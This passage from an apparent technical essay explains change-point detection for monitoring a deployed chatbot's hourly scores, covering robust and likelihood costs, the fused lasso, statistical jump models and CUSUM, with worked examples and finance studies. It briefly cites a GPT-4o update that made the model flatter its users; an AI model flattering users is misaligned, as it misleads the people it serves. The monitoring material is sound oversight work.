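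The biweight loss does have a limit, because it equals squared error for errors up to K and stays at K² for larger ones. Merging a segment of L hours with its neighbour therefore adds at most K²L to the misfit and removes a penalty of β, so every segment in the best division must last at least β/K² hours. With K = 2 and β = 7.9, the minimum is two hours, so no single score can create a change-point, even the latest. With K = 3 the maximum loss is 9, so the latest score alone can create a change-point unless the record is longer than 90 hours, which is when the penalty, 2 log n, exceeds 9.

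Capping the loss makes large changes take longer to detect. A shift of 4 standard deviations justifies a change-point after one hour under squared error, but after two hours with K = 2. In the borehole data, the penalty was 70 times the noise variance and K was 2 standard deviations, so a segment had to last at least 18 observations. When Fearnhead and Rigaill fed in the data one reading at a time, all but one of the changes appeared after 21 to 27 observations, and the last and least pronounced change took 40. In one stretch, the estimate of the latest change-point still moved back and forth as readings arrived.

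Clipping extreme scores before segmenting them discards differences that help distinguish a new regime from scattered outliers. Suppose the last three hours are 6, 10 and 15 standard deviations above normal, perhaps because a broken grader is returning nonsense. With K = 2, leaving them in the old segment adds 12 to the total being minimised. A new segment can match only one of the three, so it adds 8 for misfit plus 7.9 for the change-point, and the best fit has no change. If all three hours are instead 6 standard deviations above normal, which looks like a new regime, a new segment fits them perfectly and adds only 7.9, so the best fit has a change-point. After clipping at 2, the two cases would be identical.

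Fearnhead and Rigaill also compared the losses in six simulated scenarios with heavy-tailed noise. The biweight loss estimated the underlying level most accurately in almost all of them when the tails were heaviest, and was usually only slightly less accurate than the best alternative when the noise was close to Gaussian. The exception was a series whose segments were only slightly longer than the minimum segment length, where the method could treat real segments as runs of outliers. The results were more mixed for how well the estimated segments matched the true ones, and the Huber loss did best overall on that measure. Romano and colleagues have built the biweight loss into a live detector that looks for one change at a time.

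However, an operator should check separately for single extreme values. The biweight loss treats a bad update that lasts an hour as an outlier, but the update may have affected thousands of users.

### Costs for proportions, counts and whole distributions

Squared error suits a score with roughly constant noise. The hourly refusal rate is a proportion, and its noise depends on the number of replies. A better cost for it is twice the negative log-likelihood of the refusals. For a segment with k refusals in N replies, and p = k/N,

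C = −2[k log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)].

With 1,000 replies an hour, fifty hours at 4% followed by three at about 5.2% give a reduction of 10.2. This is slightly below the 11.3 from squared error because a higher refusal rate is also noisier. The main advantage appears when traffic varies. If the last three hours fall at night and have 100 replies each, the reduction is only about 1.1. Squared error on the hourly rates would still give 11.3 unless the operator gave the quiet hours less weight.

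For counts with no fixed total, such as complaints per hour, the cost comes from the Poisson distribution. After a long history at 5 complaints an hour, adding a change-point reduces the cost by about 3.9 for each hour at 10. Squared error scaled to the earlier noise would give a reduction of 5, because it ignores the extra variability of larger counts. Other likelihoods handle changes in variance, and Killick and colleagues used one to segment the wave data.

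*A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (Haynes, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2016) extends the idea to any change in the distribution. For a given threshold, such as 150 tokens for answer length, the share of answers below it is a proportion, so the binomial cost applies. A single threshold would miss changes elsewhere in the distribution, so the method adds up the costs over several thresholds, chosen more densely in the tails. The number of thresholds grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. This cost can detect the update in the earlier example, which changed the spread of answer lengths but not their mean.

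An earlier version of this method was slow, so its developers added a screening step that discarded unpromising times before the search. Haynes and colleagues tested the effect of this screening on simulated data with changes in both level and spread. The full search found 58% of the changes in 19 minutes, while the screened search found 39% in 2 seconds. Combining PELT with the faster-to-compute cost function found 57% in about 3 seconds. Even the full search missed over 40% of the changes, which suggests that looking for every kind of change at once is hard.

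### Penalising the size of a change instead

The fused lasso is a well-known alternative that looks similar. It fits a level fₜ to every hour and minimises

Σ(yₜ − fₜ)² + λ Σ|fₜ₊₁ − fₜ|.

The penalty depends on how far the level moves, not how many times. Researchers adopted it partly because the objective is convex, and therefore easy to minimise, and because fast exact methods for the fixed penalty were not yet available.

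For counting changes, though, the fused lasso is a poor substitute for a fixed penalty per change. One step of 2 standard deviations adds 2λ to its penalty, and ten steps of 0.2 in the same direction add the same amount in total. A fixed penalty per change would be ten times as large for the ten steps. The fused lasso can therefore use extra small steps to follow the noise around a change without increasing the penalty. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show this in simulated data with one jump from 0 to 2, where a staircase of small steps has the same penalty as the single jump and a smaller squared error. An operator would see several changes in the output when only one had happened.

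The fused lasso also underestimates the size of changes. With λ = 6 and no noise, it fits levels of 0.06 and 1 to the 50 normal hours and the three hours that are 2 standard deviations higher, so the estimated jump is less than half its true size. A fixed penalty is the same for any size of jump, so it doesn't distort the levels.

*On change point detection using the fused lasso method* (2014) shows that the fused lasso can locate changes approximately, but not exactly, as the sample grows. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out that no method can exactly date changes of fixed size in ordinary noise. The fused lasso's more serious problem is that it needs a second step to remove spurious changes before it can reliably estimate how many there are.

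Solving the fused lasso repeatedly with different weights can reduce the problem. In *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026) strengthen the penalty at some times and relax it at others after each round. If each jump's weight is the inverse of its size in the previous round, jumps that keep their size all receive about the same penalty, which approximates a fixed penalty per change. For a single series of scores, PELT already finds the exact minimum with a fixed penalty, so reweighting adds little. Reweighting is more useful when the model must also include trends, seasonal patterns or dependence between observations.

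### What consistency theorems guarantee

Truong and colleagues call a method consistent if, as the record grows without limit, the probability of finding the right number of changes approaches 1 and the largest dating error, as a fraction of the record's length, approaches 0.

Yao proved in 1988 that the commonly used penalty gives a consistent estimate of the number of changes. As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain, the theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise and a known upper limit on the number of changes. It also assumes that, as the record grows, each regime keeps a fixed share of it and each jump keeps a fixed size. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove a similar result for the biweight loss. Their result allows noise with much heavier tails but needs the same conditions on spacing and jump size.

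These two conditions matter because the penalty grows with the length of the record. A three-hour shift of 2 standard deviations at the end of a record can reduce the squared error by at most 12, however long the history before it. Once the record is longer than 403 hours, 2 log n is more than 12, and on average the shift no longer justifies a change-point. This is consistent with the theorem because three hours are a shrinking share of the record, but an operator may still care a great deal about a shift that short.

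The theorems also require the number of observations to grow inside every regime, but a live monitor adds new hours only at the end of the record. Only scoring more replies adds information about a past change. Scoring every minute instead of every hour doesn't help if the number of replies stays the same. There are 60 times as many observations, but the noise in each is almost eight times as large, so the jump shrinks relative to the noise by the same factor.

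Even then, longer regimes do not make the dates more precise, because only the observations close to a change help to date it. More data on either side only make it clearer that a change occurred. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a signal with 11 changes at lengths from 500 to 16,000 observations. As the length grew, the largest dating error, counted in observations, settled into a stable distribution instead of shrinking.

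Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz regard such theorems as a minimum standard and recommend testing a method on simulated data that resemble the real record. One of their examples shows why. A series of 200 observations alternates between two levels every ten observations, with jumps of 2 standard deviations. The changes are fairly obvious in a plot, but a criterion close to the standard penalty found none of the 19, while another selection rule found 19, all within five observations of the true times.

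Without noise, the 19 changes reduce the squared error by 200 in total but add 19 penalties of 2 log 200, which come to 201. The penalised objective is therefore slightly lower with no changes, which explains the failure. A service that switched to a lighter model at peak traffic every day could produce a series like this. Penalised segmentation would have to estimate a new level for each of the 20 segments, although the series has only two recurring levels.

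## How statistical jump models assign each moment to a regime

A statistical jump model describes a record using a small number of states that can recur, so it needs only two levels for the series that alternates every ten hours. *Fitting Jump Models* (Bemporad, Breschi and colleagues, 2017) set out the general method, which researchers in finance then adapted to stock returns.

### The objective and its two limits

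The operator first fixes the number of states, K, and the jump penalty, λ. Each state k has a centre θₖ, which is the typical score in that state. Writing sₜ for the state at hour t, the method chooses the centres and the sequence of states that minimise

(sum over all hours of loss(yₜ, θ for state sₜ)) + λ × (number of switches).

The usual loss is the squared distance between the score and the centre. An observation can also be a list of numbers, such as the refusal rate and the average answer length, in which case the centre has one value for each.

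Take eight hourly refusal rates, measured in standard deviations above normal: 0, 3, 0, 4, 6, 5, 1, 1. With two states, low (L) and high (H), the best fit depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Best sequence | Centres | Misfit | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | L H L H H H L L | 0.5 and 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 to 15 | L L L H H H L L | 1 and 5 | 8 | 2 |
| above 15 | one state throughout | 2.5 | 38 | 0 |

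At λ = 0 the method is K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns every observation to the nearest centre. K-means ignores time order, so shuffling the eight hours would give the same two clusters. It puts hour 2 in the high state because 3 is closer to 4.5 than to 0.5. Keeping hour 2 in the low state adds 2 to the misfit but avoids two switches, so it gives a lower total once λ exceeds 1. When λ exceeds 15, the penalty for two switches is larger than the reduction in misfit from giving even the three-hour rise its own state, and the model describes the whole record with a single average.

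Real data show the same progression. In *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024) applied a two-state jump model to the S&P 500 share index from 1982 to 2023. The model switched state 9.7 times a year with λ = 0, 1.7 times with λ = 15 and 0.4 times with λ = 150.

### How the fitting loop works

Finding the best centres and the best sequence at the same time is hard, but either is easy to find if the other is known. The algorithm therefore alternates between them:

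1. Start with a guess at the state sequence.
2. Set each centre to the average of the observations currently in that state.
3. Holding the centres fixed, find the state sequence with the lowest total cost.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the sequence no longer changes.

Suppose λ = 3 and the first guess puts hours 1 to 4 in state A and hours 5 to 8 in state B. The averages are 1.75 for A and 3.25 for B. Step 3 moves hour 4 to B and hours 7 and 8 to A, which gives A A A B B B A A. The new averages are 1 and 5.

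Step 3 uses dynamic programming, as optimal partitioning does. For every hour and every state, the algorithm computes the lowest cost of any sequence that ends in that state at that hour:

V(t, s) = loss(yₜ, θₛ) + min over r of [V(t−1, r) + λ if r ≠ s].

Here r is the state in the previous hour. With centres of 1 and 5, the calculation is:

| Hour | Score | Loss in A | Loss in B | Lowest cost ending in A | Lowest cost ending in B |
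|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 6 | 33 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 25 | 1 | 38 | 11 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 30 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 33 |

Hour 2 fits both states equally well, but being in B then requires a switch, which raises the total loss from 5 to 8. At hour 4 the lowest total for B is 10, made up of 6 for the first three hours in A, 3 for the switch and 1 for the misfit. Staying in A gives 15. The lowest final total is 14, in state A. Tracing the choices backwards from there gives A A A B B B A A, the same sequence as before, so the loop stops.

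The number of comparisons in each pass is proportional to the number of hours times K². A week of hourly scores with three states takes about 1,500 comparisons, even though there are about 10⁸⁰ possible state sequences.

The total cost never rises from one pass to the next, and the number of sequences is finite, so the loop always ends, but it may not reach the lowest possible cost. Suppose the first guess puts hours 1, 2, 5 and 7 in A and the others in B. Both averages are then 2.5. Since the two states are identical, the lowest-cost sequence has no switches, and the loop stops with one state and a cost of 38, even though a cost of 14 was possible. The remedy is to run the loop from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest cost. Bemporad and colleagues found that five random starts are usually enough, while Shu and colleagues used ten.

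### The link to hidden Markov models

The standard model for data with recurring states is the hidden Markov model. It describes how the data arise: a hidden state moves from one time to the next with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own distribution for the observations. Bemporad and colleagues show that the jump model's objective has an exact probabilistic meaning under five assumptions:

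- A1: The state sequence, the states' parameters (here the centres) and any input data are statistically independent of one another.
- A2: Given the states, the parameters and the inputs, the observations are independent of one another, and each depends only on its own input and the parameters of its current state.
- A3: The parameters of the different states are independent draws from the same prior distribution.
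- A4: The probability of the next state depends only on the current state, not on earlier ones. This is the Markov property.
- A5: The first state follows a given probability distribution.

Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, and the penalty for each transition is the negative logarithm of that transition's probability. With a similar term for the prior in A3, minimising the objective is the same as maximising the joint probability of the observations, the states and the parameters.

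A single λ for all switches then corresponds to a switching probability. At each step, the chance of moving to any particular other state is

e^(−λ) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−λ)).

For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the negative log-probability is half the squared distance, plus a constant. The worked example used the full squared distance, so its λ of 3 corresponds to 1.5 in the formula. With two states, that value implies an 18% chance of switching each hour, so regimes last five and a half hours on average. An operator who expected regimes of about 100 hours would set λ to 9.2 on the worked example's scale.

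Financial returns are not i.i.d. across regimes. Calm and turbulent markets have different return distributions, and a turbulent day makes another turbulent day more likely. The method allows for this because assumption A2 requires independence only within a regime, once the state is known. Even that assumption is needed only to interpret the model probabilistically. The least-squares fit is a calculation on a list of numbers, and the steps in the table above used neither independence nor the Markov property.

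The common finance version departs a long way from A2. Shu and colleagues give their model exponentially smoothed averages with half-lives of 10 to 60 trading days, so the values on neighbouring days share most of their data. Their loss is half the squared distance, and they describe a λ between 50 and 100 as typical. If λ were read as a probability, λ = 50 would mean one switch in about 10¹⁹ years, but the fitted model switched a little less than once a year. Because smoothing makes the same evidence count again on many successive days, the penalty has to be correspondingly large. λ still controls how often the model switches, but it no longer measures the chance of a switch.

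The two kinds of model also learn differently. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a hidden Markov model, adds up the probabilities of all possible state sequences, whereas the jump model uses only the best one. In the worked example, hour 2 is exactly halfway between the centres, and the jump model assigns it to the low state. A hidden Markov model with the same centres and an 18% switching probability would give hour 2 about a 5% chance of being in the high state.

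Fitting every sequence at once uses more of the information in the data, but the fitted model can switch between regimes unrealistically fast. In *Learning hidden Markov models with persistent states by penalizing jumps*, Nystrup, Lindström and Madsen (2020) report that this often happens when a hidden Markov model has the wrong form or poor estimates, and they propose the jump penalty to control it directly.

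### Accuracy on simulated returns

Nobody knows the true regimes of a real market, so researchers test accuracy on simulated data. *Greedy Online Classification of Persistent Market States Using Realized Intraday Volatility Features* (Nystrup, Kolm and Lindström, 2020) uses returns simulated from a two-state hidden Markov model based on earlier estimates for the stock market. Daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.78% in the common state, which lasted about 476 days at a time on average, and 1.74% in the rarer state, which lasted about 83.

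They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of days classified correctly in each state, averaged over the two states. If 90 days out of 100 are in the common state, a classifier that always predicts that state has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The competitor was maximum likelihood applied to a model of the correct form. Kolm (2020) gives the averages over 1,000 simulations in slides with the same title:

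| Days used for fitting | Balanced accuracy, same data: jump / likelihood | Balanced accuracy, new data: jump / likelihood | Rarer state recognised, new data: jump / likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.830 / 0.752 | 0.802 / 0.718 | 0.664 / 0.710 |
| 500 | 0.874 / 0.829 | 0.859 / 0.806 | 0.712 / 0.778 |
| 1,000 | 0.917 / 0.896 | 0.895 / 0.868 | 0.722 / 0.841 |

The jump model, a simple clustering method, beats maximum likelihood even on data from the model that maximum likelihood assumes. The main reason is probably that the data contain so few switches. At these rates a 500-day record has fewer than two on average, which is very little for estimating a switching probability. Maximum likelihood put the daily chance of leaving the common state at 18.1% on average, while the jump model put it at 0.3%. The true figure was 0.21%. The penalty adds the information that regimes last a long time,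 which the record is too short to show. This information matters less as the record grows, and the jump model's lead on the same data shrinks from eight points to two.

The jump model did worse in the last column, which covers the rarer state. After fitting on 500 days, it recognised 71.2% of the new days in that state, against 77.8% for maximum likelihood, and the gap widened to 12 percentage points with 1,000 days. The penalty on switching makes the model slow to leave the common state. An investor may accept this in return for fewer false switches, but in a monitored AI service the rarer state is usually the fault that monitoring is meant to detect.

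The balanced accuracy on new data may also overstate how well the jump model performs. The test period was 250 days, and at the simulated switching rates about half of all such periods contain no day in the rarer state. In those periods, a method presumably only has to stay in the common state, which the jump model does better. A plain average of the two states' recognition rates gives the jump model 0.805 and maximum likelihood 0.785 with a 500-day record. With a 1,000-day record, maximum likelihood scores slightly higher, at 0.849 compared with 0.836. The evidence for the jump model is therefore strongest when the record is short.

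Nystrup, Kolm and Lindström also tested two ways the assumed model could be wrong. In one, returns within each state came from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with five degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian. With 500 days, balanced accuracy on the same data was 0.859 for the jump model and 0.837 for maximum likelihood. In the other, the lengths of the regimes followed a negative binomial distribution, which violates the Markov property. Maximum likelihood did much worse here, scoring 0.740 against 0.842 for the jump model. Neither test made observations within a regime depend on one another, so the simulations don't show what happens when A2 fails.

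The results also depended on the choice of inputs. The simulated states differ mainly in volatility, and a squared distance on raw returns can hardly separate two groups with nearly the same mean. The researchers therefore gave the jump model nine features of the return series, including the size of recent changes and the standard deviation over a moving window. When they estimated volatility from ten readings a day instead of one, the model correctly identified 79.9% of rarer-state days in new data, up from 71.2%. An operator who expects a fault to make answers more erratic without changing their average would likewise have to give the jump model a measure of spread.

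### A test on three stock markets

Real returns come without true states to check the model against, so Shu and colleagues tested whether an investor could have profited from its output. Their strategy holds a share index while the model classifies the market as a bull market and moves all the money into risk-free assets when the classification changes to a bear market. The test covered 1990 to 2023 and used only data available at the time. They deducted 0.1% for each trade and delayed each trade by a day.

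The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility. On the S&P 500 it was 0.68 with the jump model, 0.54 with a hidden Markov model and 0.48 with buying and holding the index. The order was the same for Germany's DAX (0.44, 0.35 and 0.30) and Japan's Nikkei 225 (0.31, 0.19 and 0.12). On the S&P 500, the portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 26.6% with the jump model, 28.9% with the hidden Markov model and 55.2% with buying and holding.

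Part of the jump model's advantage came from trading less. Its strategy replaced 44% of the S&P 500 portfolio in an average year, compared with 141% for the hidden Markov model, whose short-lived regimes led to repeated buying and selling. The researchers tuned each model's smoothing setting on past trading results.

These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of the jump penalty, because the hidden Markov model received daily returns while the jump model received three smoothed measures of risk and return. Shu and colleagues note that the two can perform similarly when both receive only the returns, and they think the jump model's real advantage is that it can use more features. The differences are also modest given the amount of data. A Sharpe ratio measured over 34 years has a standard error of about 0.17. The error in the difference between two strategies is smaller,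 because both hold the same index most of the time, and the agreement across three markets strengthens the evidence. But a good Sharpe ratio is still only indirect evidence about regimes, because a model can achieve one by avoiding large losses even if it dates many changes badly.

### Sparse, continuous and other variants

The basic model gives every feature equal weight, so if an operator supplies twenty scores and only a few differ between regimes, the rest add noise to every distance. The sparse jump model gives each feature a weight that depends on how much the clustering reduces its variance. A limit κ on the sum of the weights forces the weights of the least useful features to zero. The algorithm alternates between fitting a jump model to the weighted features and recalculating the weights, until neither the fit nor the weights change.

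Shu and Mulvey (2024), in *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals*, fitted this version to the returns of value stocks relative to the market between 2012 and 2024. Of the 17 features they supplied, the three with the highest weights, between 10% and 11% each, all measured returns over about three months. Three features received no weight, including the one based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. K-means switched between regimes far too often to be useful when fitted to the same features. A hidden Markov model, which used only the daily returns, produced one long good period before 2019 and one long bad period afterwards, with a few brief interruptions.

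The weights reflect only the record used for fitting, which is a serious limitation in monitoring. Suppose a sycophancy score stayed flat for a year. It would not have helped to separate that year's regimes, so the sparse model would probably have given it a weight of zero. If an update then made the deployed model flatter its users, as happened with GPT-4o, the one score that moved would have no effect on the sparse model's regime assignments. An operator who cares about a particular kind of failure should keep its score in the model regardless of the weight, or monitor it separately.

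The continuous jump model assigns each time a set of state probabilities, such as 70% normal and 30% degraded, instead of a single state. This gives the operator some indication of how uncertain each assignment is. Shu and colleagues found no significant difference between the continuous and discrete versions in their trading strategy. This is unsurprising because the strategy has only two positions and so can make little use of a probability.

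*Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) extends the model to accept categories as well as numbers and to fill in missing values. A monitor may need both if, for example, it records the most common reason for refusal each hour and has no data for hours when the grader was down. Lindström and Persson (2025), in *Robust statistical jump models*, replace the squared distance with robust distance measures to limit how far one extreme score can pull a centre from the rest of its state. The Huber and biweight losses serve the same purpose in penalised segmentation.

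### Recurring states or separate segments

Penalised segmentation is a special case of the jump model. If K is at least as large as the number of segments, every segment can have its own state, and the two objectives are identical when β = λ. A smaller K forces some segments to share a level.

Sharing does not by itself make changes easier to find. In the alternating series, the standard penalty narrowly outweighed the gain from all 19 changes. The gain and the total penalty are exactly the same for a two-state jump model with that penalty, so its best fit also has a single state.

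A jump model can often safely use a lower penalty than penalised segmentation, because it can only switch to a level that already describes many other hours. Penalised segmentation chooses the level of each new segment freely, so the level can follow the noise. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the two centres are 0 and 2, in standard deviations. In penalised segmentation, a single hour in the middle of a normal regime gets its own segment if it is more than 3.16 standard deviations from normal in either direction, which Gaussian noise produces about once in 640 hours. In the jump model, the hour moves to the high state only if its score is above 3.5, which happens about once in 4,300 hours. For a given run of two or three hours, the difference in false-alarm rates is smaller, about a factor of two. At a penalty of 5, the 19 real switches add 95 in penalties and reduce the squared error by 200,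 so the jump model finds them all in the noise-free series.

Pooling also gives more precise estimates of the levels. In the alternating series, the average of one ten-hour segment has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the average of all 100 hours in a state. If a provider moves to a lighter model at peak traffic every day, each day's peak adds data to the estimate of the lighter model's refusal rate.

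An operator can also name a recurring state. Penalised segmentation would show that the score changed at six o'clock, and the operator would have to find out why. A jump model would show that the score had returned to state B, and if the operator had earlier traced state B to the lighter model, that would be the first explanation to check. The match would not prove that the lighter model was responsible, because an influx of new users could raise refusals to the same level, and a jump model fitted only to the refusal rate would assign both situations to the same state. Adding the score on probe prompts as a second feature would separate the two, given enough states, because new users do not affect the probes.

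The main drawback is that the operator has to fix K in advance, and the model can miss a change if K is wrong. In the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, for example, suppose a sycophancy score had stood 4 standard deviations above normal for 60 hours after the update, then 2 above normal for 24 hours after the prompt patch, with 100 normal hours in total before and after. A model with three states would fit this perfectly. A model with two would have to group the patched hours with either the normal hours, which adds 77 to the squared error, or the update hours, which adds 69. The best fit would therefore be a single high regime of 84 hours with no switch at the patch, and the operator would conclude that the patch had done nothing. Penalised segmentation would find all three changes at any ordinary penalty.

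If K is too high, the extra states can fit noise and split one regime in two. Shu and colleagues used two states throughout, partly because two are easier to interpret, though they acknowledge that statistical criteria often favour more. In *Generalized information criteria for high-dimensional sparse statistical jump models*, Cortese, Kolm and Lindström (2026) derive criteria that weigh the model's fit against its complexity. The criteria selected the correct settings with high probability in simulations, and favoured three states for the MSCI indexes of developed and emerging stock markets. Such criteria can only be used to identify kinds of behaviour already in the record, and a newly deployed model may have shown just one.

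## What a jump penalty gains over a fixed window in live monitoring

Fitting a jump model requires a complete record, but a live monitor can fit the centres to past data, hold them fixed and label each new hour as it arrives. With two states, this is the same calculation as CUSUM, a detector that Ewan Page introduced in 1954. CUSUM keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. Statisticians have studied its false alarms and detection delays closely, and their results also apply to the jump model.

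### One accumulated cost per state

The live update that Kolm presents adds one row an hour to the dynamic programme from the fitting loop. It needs only the newest scores and one accumulated cost for each state, the lowest cost of any sequence that ends there. Each hour, the update does the following:

1. For each state, take the smaller of its own accumulated cost and the lowest cost of any other state plus λ.
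2. Add the misfit between the new score and the state's centre.
3. Report the state with the lowest total.

The operator can then delete the older scores. Shu and colleagues instead keep them and, every evening, rerun the dynamic programme over the last 3,000 trading days and report only the final state. This state is the same as if the update had started 3,000 trading days earlier. They refit the centres every six months.

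Step 1 also limits any state's lead over another to at most λ when the next score arrives, however well that state has fitted in the past, because a sequence can always switch states for a penalty of λ.

### Why two states amount to a CUSUM

The two states are normal and high, and D is the accumulated cost of the normal state minus that of the high state. Step 1 limits D to between −λ and λ. Step 2 adds the hour's evidence, which is the misfit in the normal state minus the misfit in the high state. The reported state is high whenever D is above zero.

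During a long normal regime, most hours push D down, so it keeps returning to −λ and can go no lower. For the label to change, D has to climb from −λ to above zero, so the evidence since it last stood at −λ has to exceed λ. Writing W for D + λ gives

W = max(0, previous W + new evidence),

with an alarm when W exceeds λ. This is Page's CUSUM with a threshold of λ. The upper limit on D has no effect until after the alarm.

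In the following example, λ is 7, the centres are 0 and 2 standard deviations, and the misfit is half the squared distance, as in the finance version. With the full squared distance, the same behaviour would need a λ of 14. An hour with score y then adds 2(y − 1) to the evidence when the misfit is half the squared distance. The limits have already been applied to D.

| Hour | Score | Evidence | D | W | Reported state |
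|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −7.0 | 0 | normal |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 | normal |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 | normal |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 | high |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 6.2 | normal |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 9.2 | high |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | high |
| 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 | high |

The sum that triggers the alarm at hour 4 covers three hours because the last restart was at hour 1, not because the operator chose a three-hour window. A weaker shift would have taken longer to reach the threshold, so the sum would have covered more hours.

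### When a label becomes final

The label in the table goes from high to normal and back between hours 4 and 6, although the scores appear to change only once. Such flicker is common because W has usually only just passed the threshold when the label changes. If the centres are one standard deviation apart and the score really has moved from one to the other, the label returns to normal at least once in about 30% of cases.

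The operator can prevent this by waiting until D reaches the opposite bound, which happens at hour 8. Šrámek, Brejová and Vinař show why that bound is special. In *On-line Viterbi Algorithm and Its Relationship to Random Walks* (Šrámek, Brejová and Vinař, 2007), they study the equivalent calculation for a two-state hidden Markov model. Once D reaches λ, the cheapest way to be in the normal state an hour later is to be in the high state now and pay for a switch. The cheapest way to be in the high state is to stay there. Both routes pass through the high state at hour 8, so no later score can alter the labels up to that point. (Refitting the centres still can.)

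Tracing the sequence back from hour 8 shows that the high state began at hour 2, just after the last restart. The operator receives one alarm with its start time. A 50-hour moving sum would have produced a series of alarms from overlapping windows, and someone would have had to merge them.

Waiting roughly doubles the delay, because the evidence has to reach 2λ instead of λ. The operator can avoid the extra delay by halving the penalty. With λ at 3.5, D has to travel from −3.5 to 3.5, so the first alarm comes at the same hour as under the original rule with λ at 7. However, the original rule usually withdraws a false alarm within a few hours, while the waiting rule keeps the wrong label until an equally strong case for the normal state has built up. With centres one standard deviation apart, that takes about 14 hours. I expect most operators to prefer the waiting rule, since a label that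 changes every hour is hard to act on, but the original rule might suit an automatic fallback that is expensive to leave on.

### How often it alarms falsely and how fast it reacts

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres are 0 for the normal state and Δ for the high state. An hour with score y then adds Δ(y − Δ/2) to the evidence for the high state. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the score's probability density in the high state divided by its density in the normal state.

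While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, and so does the product of the ratios over any number of hours. Because this product is also positive, the chance that it ever reaches e^λ is at most e^(−λ). Each restart of the CUSUM begins a new attempt, so a false alarm takes at least e^λ attempts on average. Each attempt lasts at least an hour, so the average run length is at least e^λ hours, the bound given in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012).

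After a shift of Δ, each hour adds Δ²/2 to the evidence on average, so the delay is about 2λ/Δ². With λ at 7, the delay is about 14 hours for Δ = 1 and 3.5 hours for Δ = 2. In the running example, these shifts are rises in the refusal rate from 4% to 4.62% and to 5.24%. The average run length at this λ is at least 1,097 hours, or about six and a half weeks.

The true run length is much longer than the guarantee. In *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021), a CUSUM for a shift of 1 has an average run length of 5,000 observations at a threshold of 6.67, where the guarantee, e^λ, is 788. By the same calculation, a threshold of 7 gives about 7,000 hours, or more than nine months. The guarantee is loose because most attempts last longer than an hour and because the sum usually overshoots the threshold.

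The gap between e^λ and the actual run length is wider still for small shifts. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with a shift of 0.1 and a threshold of 2, for which e^λ is about 7 observations and the actual run length is about 1,000. In the paper's simulated record, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, which was lucky because the average delay at that setting is about 250. With a threshold of 1, the same record produced a false alarm at observation 112.

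Raising the jump penalty λ makes false alarms rarer much faster than it lengthens detection delays. An increase of 2.3 in λ makes the time between false alarms about ten times as long but adds only 4.6 hours to the delay in detecting a shift of 1.

No detector can do much better than CUSUM under the same assumptions. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for long run lengths, any detector's worst-case delay is at least about the logarithm of its run length, divided by the average evidence per observation after the change. CUSUM reaches this limit, and Xie and colleagues report that later work showed it to be exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. That measure is pessimistic because it assumes that the scores just before the change were as unhelpful as possible, which for CUSUM means that the sum was at zero when the change came. The theorem requires independent observations and known distributions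 before and after the change, and hourly scores from a chatbot may satisfy neither condition.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's limit within a single reply, where the change is the point at which a language model starts to make things up. It estimates that its 33 measurements supply about 3.5 units of evidence per token, which puts the limit at around 1.3 tokens for a run length of about 100. This assumes the measurements are unrelated. If they overlap, each token supplies less evidence and the real limit is higher.

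### Shifts that fall between two states

The delay calculation assumed that the score moves exactly to the high centre. If it moves by μ instead, each hour adds Δ(μ − Δ/2) on average. This average is zero when μ is half the distance between the centres and negative when μ is smaller, because the score is then closer to the normal centre.

The next table shows how long the average evidence takes to reach the threshold for a CUSUM with centres 1 apart and λ = 7. The last column gives the same time for a 50-hour moving sum with a threshold of 3.1, which has about the same average run length as the CUSUM.

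| Actual shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM (hours) | 50-hour moving sum (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | never |
| 0.5 | never | 44 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 37 |
| 1 | 14 | 22 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |

CUSUM detects shifts above about three quarters of a standard deviation faster than the moving sum does, and it detects the largest in less than half the time. Its advantage is greatest for the largest shifts because it needs only a few hours of strong evidence, while the moving sum still averages those hours with dozens of normal ones. The moving sum is faster for smaller shifts. Shortening its window would bring it closer to CUSUM on large shifts, but it would lose its advantage on small ones.

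As with the moving sum, "never" describes the average, and noise can still cause an alarm. After a shift of 0.2, the first alarm comes after about 700 hours, or a month. The label soon switches back as more evidence comes in, so the reported state would be high only about 1% of the time, even though the score had moved permanently. Romano and colleagues conclude that Page's method can have almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size.

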